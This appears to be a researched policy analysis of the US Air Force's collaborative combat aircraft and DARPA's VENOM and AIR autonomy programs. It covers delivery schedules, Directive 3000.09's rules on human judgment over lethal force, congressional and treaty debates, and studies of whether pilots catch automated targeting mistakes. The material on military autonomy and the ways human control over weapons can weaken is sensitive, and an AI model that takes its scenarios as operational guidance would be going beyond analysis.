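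If the Air Force has exactly 150 CCA at the end of 2030 and 500 at the end of 2032, production would have to rise sharply. Deliveries would average about 33 a year from June 2026 to the end of 2030, then 175 a year for the next two years. The increase would be smaller if the Air Force had many more than 150 by the end of 2030, and the September goal may mean that it now plans to.

Money could also be a limit. Price estimates for a CCA have ranged from $5 million to $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At those prices, the extra 350 aircraft would cost between $1.75 billion and $10.5 billion, not including fuel, maintenance, weapons or software licenses. The higher figure is about four times the Air Force's entire CCA request for fiscal 2027.

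The new goal of 500 aircraft in service in 2032 improves the prospects of companies hoping to sell later software. If Increment 2 production contracts don't come until about 2029, many of those aircraft will have to be Increment 1 jets. They will have started with software chosen in 2027, and some of it will be due for replacement by 2032.

### Which CCA could use the results

The table combines the two schedules. Everything after December 2026 is a plan, and the dates marked "estimate" are extrapolations from Increment 1, not Air Force targets.

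| Date | VENOM and AIR | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First three F-16s reach Eglin | Two companies win prototype contracts |
| August 2025 | STR receives further AIR funding | First prototype flies |
| October 2025 | Hoped-for start of testing | Second prototype flies |
| June 2026 | First flights of modified F-16s | Production contracts for Increment 1 |
| July 2026 | First flights under an agent's control | First missile shot, at a digital target |
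| October 2026 | | F-22 pilot directs a CCA; first multi-ship flight |
| December 2026 | | First large exercise, Emerald Flag |
| May 2027 | | Increment 2 concept work could end |
| Summer 2027 | | Air Force chooses main software provider for Increment 1 |
| August 2027 to August 2028 | Expansion to multi-ship flights | |
| February 2028 | STR's AIR contract ends | |
| October 2028 | | First Increment 2 flight (estimate) |
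| August 2029 | | Increment 2 production contracts (estimate) |
| End of the decade | | More than 150 CCA |
| 2032 | | At least 500 CCA; six-year software pool ends |

AIR will almost certainly be too late for the first software on Increment 1. The Air Force plans to choose its main software provider by summer 2027, and Highland's window for multi-ship flights opens that August. A contractor could use some of AIR's simulation models or early flight data before then, but would have very little time to turn them into something the Air Force could evaluate.

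A later update to the same aircraft is more realistic. Collins and Shield AI needed at least five months to get from selection to a first flight on a CCA. The Air Force then allowed about 17 months, from February 2026 to summer 2027, for the software to become ready for operational use. Adding those roughly 22 months to Highland's window puts the update between June 2029 and June 2030.

This estimate is optimistic about AIR. It assumes that an agent is good enough to hand over as soon as the multi-ship flights begin, although those flights are meant to find its faults. It leaves out DARPA's planned tests on an uncrewed aircraft and any time lost to the Pentagon's policy review before fielding. It also assumes that one of the six companies in the software pool will want the agent. However, a company that added the agent to software already flying on CCA might not need the full 17 months, because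 it would have less new code to verify.

Increment 2 fits AIR's schedule better. If its prototypes fly in late 2028, their software will still be changing when AIR's multi-ship results arrive, and engineers could adapt an agent to the new aircraft before production begins. A delay to Increment 2 would give AIR more time, but also Shield AI, Collins and Anduril. Any later batch could use AIR's results with time to spare, though the Air Force has published no dates for one.

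### Doubts about the dates

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026 by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that continuing delays to the Pentagon's largest weapons programs were a sign of "overly optimistic time frames". Those programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects the average to rise.

GAO's 12-year average is a poor basis for forecasting CCA, because it includes submarines, nuclear missiles and other projects much bigger than a small jet that has already flown. Counting 12 years from the first CCA contracts in January 2024 would give 2036. GAO also did not assess CCA separately.

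The Pentagon uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition for projects it hopes to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that took this route began with immature technologies, and GAO found that some programs were ending without anything the military could field. GAO recommended that such programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

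Two weeks before GAO published its report, the Air Force's Helfrich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early contracts showed both CCA aircraft were mature enough for full-scale manufacturing. That is a reasonable claim about the airframes, which had been flying for months. It is less reassuring about the software, because the April crash had required a software fix and the mission autonomy was still a year from its deadline.

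VENOM's supporters can also use GAO's advice to make a decent argument for keeping AIR outside CCA. Long-range combat by several AI-flown aircraft is an immature technology that could delay a purchase. If AIR fails or runs late, the Air Force can still field CCA with simpler software.

Congress is also concerned about what CCA will add to a shrinking fighter force. Meink told Congress in May that the Air Force had 1,098 fighters in its combat inventory, 47 fewer than the law then required. CCA can't count toward that requirement, because the law defines a fighter as an aircraft with one or two people aboard. The Air Force says that CCA will support crewed fighters without replacing them, and it doesn't count CCA toward its goal of 1,558 fighters by 2035.

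The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) lists how quickly to bring in collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and how to count them, among the questions Congress might consider. It also cites a July forecast by the Congressional Budget Office that the fighter fleet will keep shrinking until 2030. This puts pressure on the Air Force to get CCA into service before then, even if their first software can do only fairly simple jobs.

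## What rules and officials say about human judgment over lethal force

Even a CCA with fairly simple software can carry a missile, and someone has to decide when it fires, but the VENOM flights don't settle who. A VENOM pilot can start and stop the agent, and according to AVweb's *F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Trials For U.S. Air Force VENOM Program*, pilots also give feedback in simulation and after flights on whether the software is making appropriate decisions. That is oversight of an experiment, and neither July release covers who would authorize a shot. DARPA wrote only that the tests would help human pilots "command and orchestrate" teams of uncrewed aircraft, which could describe a pilot who approves every shot or one who sends four jets to clear an area and leaves the details to them.

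DARPA was describing ACE when it said that a person "may" select targets and weapons, but *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) presents the remark as a description of CCA. The word "may" also doesn't oblige anyone to keep a person in that role.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Pentagon's general policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). In January 2023 it replaced the first version, which dated from November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the most recent in March 2026, so there was no revision in 2025. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, but no new text appeared to be public by early December.

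The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised", which corresponds to having a human on the loop.

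The classification depends on who picks the target, not on how well the machine flies. A jet that took off, dodged missiles and landed by itself would be semi-autonomous if a person chose everything it attacked. A much simpler drone that circled until it detected a radar, then dived on it, would be autonomous.

Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human in the loop, so it doesn't ban weapons that fire without human approval. A commander could exercise judgment long before a shot, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",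 Breaking Defense reported.

The directive is more specific about testing and controls. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and give the operator a clear way to turn functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt, look for unexpected behavior, and confirm that engineers can reprogram any AI quickly. The Pentagon wants the risk of unintended attacks kept to an acceptable level, rather than eliminated, by a weapon that still does its job.

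### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

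In the development review, officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that military lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence, including tests under realistic conditions, adequate operator training and a completed legal review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

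The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks by hitting "materiel", meaning equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by hitting materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include a radar jammer

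The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the rest of the directive, so designers would still have to provide for human judgment and lawyers would still have to examine the weapon. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defense to give notice when the Pentagon issues a waiver.

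Outsiders can't easily check how the review works in practice. Reporters asked the Pentagon for months whether it had approved any autonomous weapons under the 2023 rules, and officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There also seems to be no public record of whether any CCA has gone through the review.

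Most research happens too early to require the three officials' review. Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. DARPA could therefore probably train an agent to pick its own simulated targets, and fly it on a VENOM jet, without asking the officials. The Air Force also did not need fielding approval for July's missile shot at a digital target. The officials' review would matter once the Air Force wanted to put such an agent in an armed CCA and use it in combat.

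### When the pilot names the target

If an F-22 pilot picks out one enemy fighter and orders a CCA to shoot it down, the engagement is semi-autonomous. If the CCA cannot pick targets itself in any mode, the Air Force can develop and field it without the senior review. The CCA must still meet the requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review, and Pentagon acquisition rules must require someone to document why the exemption applies.

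An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single aircraft. The directive's example is a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so the pilot could select four approaching fighters and let two CCA divide them up. If the pilot ordered the CCA to attack every fighter of a certain model, the engagement would not be semi-autonomous, because a type of aircraft isn't a specific group.

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator, prioritize the ones the operator selects, and choose when to fire. So the F-22 pilot might select a target and the missile launch a minute later without anyone approving the shot at that moment.

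In that minute, the enemy fighter may turn and drop off the radar, and the CCA may mistake another aircraft nearby for the one the pilot named. Even if that aircraft also belonged to the enemy, shooting it down would be an unintended engagement unless the commander had meant to attack it too. A CCA that can't complete the attack as intended has to break off or request further input from the pilot.

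### When the aircraft picks the target

Suppose the pilot tells the CCA to patrol a box of airspace for 30 minutes and shoot down any enemy fighter that enters. The pilot has chosen an area, a time and a type of target, but the CCA picks the individual aircraft. That makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the pilot watches the whole time and can call off an attack.

An offensive patrol like this fits none of the exemptions, so the Air Force would need both senior approvals or a waiver. That would be true even if pilots planned to use the autonomous mode only rarely, because the directive requires review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A commander couldn't avoid the review by changing how an already fielded CCA operates, because the directive forbids using or modifying a weapon that way without approval. If the officials refused, the Air Force could not develop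 or field a CCA with that mode.

If the CCA found a fighter in the box, but had to ask the pilot for approval and wait for a yes, the pilot would be selecting the target and the weapon would be semi-autonomous again. Much of the same software could run in both versions. The legal difference might depend only on whether the CCA has to wait for an answer and what it does if the radio link fails before the answer arrives.

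Defensive shots are harder to classify. A CCA that automatically shot down a missile heading for the F-22 would probably qualify for an exemption, provided the pilot supervised it. If the enemy fighter that launched the missile were about to launch another, the Air Force could call shooting down the fighter a defense of the F-22 too. But the exemption covers only local defense against materiel, and it is unclear whether a fighter with a pilot inside counts as materiel. I doubt the exemption was written with a long-range air battle in mind, and it is a poor fit for an uncrewed aircraft that roams ahead of the crewed ones.

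The directive also limits how freely the Air Force can swap software, even if A-GRA makes new software quick to install. If the officials had approved a CCA that picks its own targets, and the Air Force then replaced its mission autonomy with an agent from AIR, the change could require a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The reviews would be required if the new algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed so much that they fell outside the earlier approval. An update to a CCA that attacks only named targets wouldn't need the senior review, but the Air Force would still have to check that the update hadn't weakened any critical safety features.

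### What officials have said about CCA

As Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall spoke unusually openly about machines deciding to fire. In November 2023, he told The New York Times that requiring a human decision for each engagement could mean losing, and that an enemy probably wouldn't accept such a limit. On May 2, 2024, he rode in the X-62A while AI flew it. Afterward he told the Associated Press that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons in war, and that humans would always oversee the use of weapons.

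Those remarks are compatible if "oversight" means that a person supervises and can intervene, but they are hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must approve each shot.

In 2026 the Air Force has taken a stricter position in public. When it announced the July missile test, it said that a human operator always decides whether to release a weapon. Taken literally, this rules out the patrol in which a CCA picks and attacks its own targets. It also rules out letting the CCA choose when to fire at a target the pilot has named, which the directive would allow. So the Air Force has promised more than Pentagon policy requires and could drop the promise later without breaking that policy.

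DARPA's officials have been vaguer. In July, Valpiani said that AI could "help humans manage this complexity" in long-range combat, which implies a role for people but doesn't specify it. AIR's goal of uncrewed aircraft with minimal human oversight doesn't necessarily contradict the Air Force's statement about CCA, because an aircraft could fly, search and maneuver almost unsupervised while a person approved its shots. But DARPA hasn't said that this is the plan, and the Air Force's statement may not apply to AIR's agents.

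### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. If the Pentagon has since finished the update without publishing it, some of the rules above may already be out of date.

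The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A pilot can do both after a CCA has picked its own target, so the definition would fit a human on the loop as well as in the loop. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which might contain guidance the public never sees.

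A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Friendly fire is a particular concern for CCA, which will carry missiles in the same airspace as the crewed fighters they support.

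Others want the Pentagon to change the definitions. Just Security's article argues for tightening them, because people use "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes a bigger change. It would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

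Before an F-22 pilot selects a target, software on several aircraft might already have found it, identified it as an enemy and put it at the top of a list. The directive treats this as semi-autonomous because the pilot makes the final selection, but a definition that covered all of these steps might not classify it that way.

### Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, finished on June 10, repeats the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and sets more detailed requirements for weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would also have to keep records of the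 data and logic it used to select targets.

Manual control of a CCA could be difficult to provide, because an F-22 pilot can't fly a second jet by hand. The Air Force might meet the requirement with an operator on the ground, or with a command that lets the F-22 pilot send the CCA home, if Congress and the Pentagon accept that as control. Target records should be easier to provide, and they would help investigators find out why a CCA fired.

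The committee would also write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon couldn't abolish it by revising the directive. The committee would create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and bar autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so testing could be a weak point. The committee's text was still a draft, and Congress was apparently still working on the defense bill in early December.

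The Pentagon has tried to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. The Arms Control Association reported that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That dispute wasn't about CCA, but if the Pentagon applied the same terms to mission autonomy, a company couldn't use its contract to require a pilot to approve every shot.

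### Talks with China and at the United Nations

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

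The understanding on military decisions is known only from one American official's account. There is no text, and neither government has defined "involved". A pilot who approves each shot is involved, but arguably so is a commander who sends a CCA to hunt in a box of airspace and then does nothing else. The two countries made a firmer statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that statement in writing, but it didn't cover air combat.

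UN negotiations may be moving toward looser rules. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) that negotiators had removed from draft UN rules a requirement that a human check the target before a strike. In its headline, UNN attributed the weakening to the United States and Russia. The report is thin evidence of what the negotiators agreed, but the change would be consistent with Directive 3000.09, which has never required such a check.

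## Whether human judgment can be kept in fast, long-range air combat

The Air Force has promised that a person will always make the decision to release a weapon. Whether it can keep that promise depends on how much time a pilot has, whether the radio link works, and how carefully people check a machine's recommendations.

### Three positions

The Air Force says publicly that a person will approve each shot. Moscioni, who flew electronic warfare jets for the Navy, agrees that drones still need a human in the loop and adds that pilots must be confident a CCA will attack the correct aircraft. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems wins $4 million in DARPA cash for AI programme* describes armed forces around the world as still "wedded to human-in-the-loop models".

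Another position is that a person can set the task and its limits, then let the machine act within them, as with the CCA that patrols a box of airspace and picks its own targets. Kendall leaned toward this view when he said that requiring a human decision each time could mean losing. People would then exercise their judgment in setting the limits, which they can do before the fight, when they have time to think.

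The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and others expect human control to erode unless a treaty protects it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that militaries are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against.

But the ICRC's advocacy paper, ICRC (2026), proposes banning only autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of all the others and keep them away from civilians. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

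In air combat, this is closer to Kendall's view than it first appears. A fighter is a military target for as long as it flies, whereas the status of a truck or a person can change within minutes. The ICRC lists warships, which have crews, among the objects militaries already attack with autonomous weapons, so it presumably wouldn't count a crewed fighter as a human target. A CCA patrolling an empty stretch of ocean for 30 minutes might therefore meet the limits on target, area and time.

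Predictability would be harder to ensure. The ICRC reads the law as requiring a commander to be sure, before activating an autonomous weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It is especially doubtful about swarms that rely on machine learning, because they can develop group behavior that nobody planned. This objection would apply to an AIR agent that picked targets for four aircraft but not to one that only flew them, because the ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select and attack targets.

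A treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to constrain CCA soon. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported in September that 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 voting members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the convention's review conference failed to start negotiations in November after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reported that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

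The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists the July VENOM flights as a potential hazard, with no harm reported. The entry, *AI-Controlled F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Testing Under DARPA VENOM Program*, bases the listing on what such aircraft might do later, including making lethal decisions by themselves. Its text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

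### How much time a pilot would have

The most common argument against human approval is that air combat is too fast for it. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from tests.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 300 meters per second each, so that they close at 600. The time until they meet is the distance divided by the closing speed:

- From 80 kilometers, they have about 133 seconds.
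- From 5 kilometers, they have about 8 seconds.

If one pilot had to make eight firing decisions during those 133 seconds, each could take about 17 seconds on average.

The argument from speed is therefore strong in a dogfight and much weaker at long range. Eight seconds is very little time to understand a situation, pick a target and approve a shot. But a pilot can answer a clear question in 17 seconds, and 133 seconds is plenty of time to approve a single shot.

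But the pilot could have much less time than this, because the enemy has missiles too. Suppose the enemy can fire effectively from 50 kilometers and the pilot wants to shoot first. The aircraft cover the 30 kilometers before that point in 50 seconds, which leaves about 6 seconds for each of the eight decisions. The decisions may also come close together, while the pilot is busy flying and avoiding missiles.

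Other omitted factors help the pilot. The pilot may have been watching the enemy for several minutes before the range fell to 80 kilometers. One approval might also cover a group of four aircraft, as Directive 3000.09 allows. The pilot might even be able to call off a mistaken shot while the missile is in flight, if it can still receive commands.

The biggest omission is misidentification. A pilot with 17 seconds almost certainly has time to approve a recommendation, but may not have time to discover that it is wrong and the target is friendly. Finding that out may require a second sensor, a radio call or a wait to see where the aircraft turns, and jamming can delay all of these.

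### Jamming, accountability and the enemy's choices

If a CCA can't fire without approval, an enemy could keep it from firing by jamming the radio link. This is a good argument for letting it act within preset limits when the link fails.

The usual alternative is for the CCA to finish any attack the pilot has already ordered, then hold its fire or return to base. That could leave the crewed fighter without help when it most needs it. But nobody is aboard the CCA, so the Air Force can accept more risk to it than to a crewed jet in order to avoid shooting down the wrong aircraft.

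An enemy able to cut the link may also be able to fool the CCA's sensors. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and other deception make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. The CCA would then be making its own firing decisions when its information was worst. Better radios would reduce this risk and help a supervisor intervene, as the ICRC proposes. DARPA lists communications that survive electronic warfare among the research interests of Patrick Highland, AIR's program manager. The ICRC would also require weapons to deactivate or neutralize themselves where necessary, but a CCA that locked its weapons whenever it lost contact would again give the enemy a reason to jam it.

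The objection about accountability would remain even if the machine rarely made mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that it would be hard to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator can't understand. It also sees significant legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible in civil cases. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign it helped found, told delegates at the UN talks that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

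Defenders of preset limits can reply that a person always decides to send the weapon. The ICRC agrees that this person remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful, though its paper does not cover how to hold users to account. The reply works well when a commander sends a CCA to hunt in airspace full of airliners, but less well when the software carries out a commander's sensible order in a way nobody foresaw.

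Requiring human approval doesn't fully solve this problem either. If a pilot has six seconds to accept or reject a recommendation, investigators will know whom to blame for a mistake, even though the pilot may have had little chance to prevent it.

Kendall also argued that an enemy probably wouldn't accept a rule requiring human approval. In a close fight, an aircraft that didn't have to wait for it could have a large advantage. At long range, a few seconds may matter less than finding the enemy first or avoiding decoys, and firing quickly at the wrong target wastes a missile or kills an ally.

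Supporters of a treaty want it to bind both sides. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called for limits before such weapons spread "beyond control", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries adopted before armies had widely developed or used them.

But a blinding laser was probably easier to give up than a faster shot in air combat. It would also be hard to check whether an enemy's aircraft waits for human approval, because that could depend on a software setting. Russia's behavior at the November conference gives Kendall's argument some support.

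### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Human approval provides little protection if the person accepts whatever the machine recommends. The most relevant experiment is in Scielzo and Lin's *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025). They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCA against enemy air defenses. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes and had to sort five contacts into real targets and decoys.

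The tablet combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact. A score above 80 percent amounted to a recommendation to attack. The scores were all right in one mission and all wrong in another. In the other two, they switched from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the first three contacts. Participants could check the readings from individual aircraft, and they learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

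Participants' trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in the missions that began with good advice and 2.4 in those that began with bad advice. They also followed more recommendations and identified contacts more accurately when the early advice was good. Their trust didn't change significantly when the quality of the advice changed partway through.

Participants trusted the system less when it misled them from the start, so they did not follow it blindly. But bad advice still made their decisions worse, even though they could check it. The lasting effect of first impressions is also worrying, because an enemy could let a CCA identify a few real targets before introducing decoys. Participants had up to three minutes per contact on average, more than ten times the 17 seconds in the illustration. CAE, the simulator company that employs both researchers, paid for the study.

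A busy pilot may also accept more advice from automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators on simulated flying tasks, with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was higher, but the trust they reported did not predict how much they used it. A pilot who claims to be skeptical of a CCA might therefore still approve its suggestions in a hard fight. That isn't always bad, because aviators who used the automation more scored higher. However, the tasks did not involve weapons, and a wrong answer only lowered the aviator's score.

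Experienced pilots may be better at judging aircraft one at a time. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force experiment in which 13 fighter pilots each monitored four simulated CCA through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made errors. The pilots' workload rose, but they did not lose trust in the other three. This is encouraging for human supervision, but Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned that the sample was small and that others need to repeat the work. Watching for a faulty aircraft is also a different task from checking whether a working one has identified the right target.

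It is unclear how many aircraft one person can supervise, and neither of two experiments with drones supports a firm limit for CCA. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave five military helicopter pilots up to seven simulated drones and measured how quickly the pilots' eyes found a particular one. The median time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three, which suggested that pilots were starting to lose track. But it fell to 0.54 with four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with search-and-rescue drones, Hartzler and Scielzo found that people with more to do performed significantly worse.

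### What ACE measured in the air

People may behave differently in a simulator because nobody can die there. ACE also studied trust during real flights, as part of its aim to let software handle a dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. According to DARPA, Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. In January 2023 the program moved to a large trust test in simulators and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A.

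*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine pilots who each managed a mission while monitoring an agent in live mock dogfights. Highland appears to be the officer who now runs AIR. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and when they disengaged the autonomy. These signs matched the pilots' own reports of trust well enough to serve as possible real-time measures, but the researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

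For lethal force, the most important distinction is between justified and misplaced trust in the agent. A pilot who rarely looks at the agent may have good reason to trust it or may be about to miss a mistake. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* described the next step as comparing pilots' trust with what the software could do, then adjusting the trust to match.

In a more recent paper, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other combat tasks. Pilots using it performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The aircraft flew real combat maneuvers, but the researchers simulated the agent's control. ACE partly funded the work.

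A CCA could use a similar aid to warn a pilot that a target needs a closer look. But ACE studied pilots supervising software that flew the aircraft they were sitting in. Those pilots could feel a bad turn at once and had a strong personal reason to stop it. A pilot approving a shot by a distant CCA can't feel what the aircraft is doing and may see only a symbol on a screen.

### What VENOM and CCA flights could settle

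The multi-ship flights that DARPA plans for the VENOM jets would be a good chance to compare ways of keeping a person involved. Pilots could fly the same simulated engagement several times, first approving every shot, then approving groups of targets, then setting limits in advance. Testers could count enemy losses, friendly losses and attacks on the wrong aircraft. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has announced such a comparison.

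To test deference, testers would need to plant deliberate mistakes, such as a decoy or a friendly aircraft after a run of correct recommendations, and see how often pilots caught them. They should repeat the test over many months, because pilots may grow careless as they get used to an agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) also examined trust over a long period in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, drawing on more than 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023.

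VENOM is less suited to testing lost links, because the pilot sits in the aircraft that the agent flies. Testers could delay the pilot's commands artificially, but a test with CCA would be more realistic. An F-22 pilot could direct several CCA against opponents free to jam the radios and change their plans. Emerald Flag, which focuses on networks, could help prepare for such a test. If AIR moves to an uncrewed combat aircraft as planned, testers could also find out whether supervision that worked from inside an F-16 still works from a distance.

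If approving each shot added only a few seconds and pilots caught most mistakes, the military case for preset limits at long range would be much weaker. The Air Force's promise of a human decision would offer less protection than it appears to if pilots approved most of the false targets. Good results against cooperative opponents would be weak evidence for either conclusion.

Testing can't determine how many mistaken shots are acceptable to save one friendly pilot, whether a country should accept a military disadvantage for the sake of a treaty, or whether a person should make the decision to kill even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) objects to autonomous weapons partly on grounds of human dignity, and a lower error rate doesn't answer that objection. An opponent who cares only about preventing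 wrongful deaths might accept autonomous weapons if the machine proved more accurate than the pilot.
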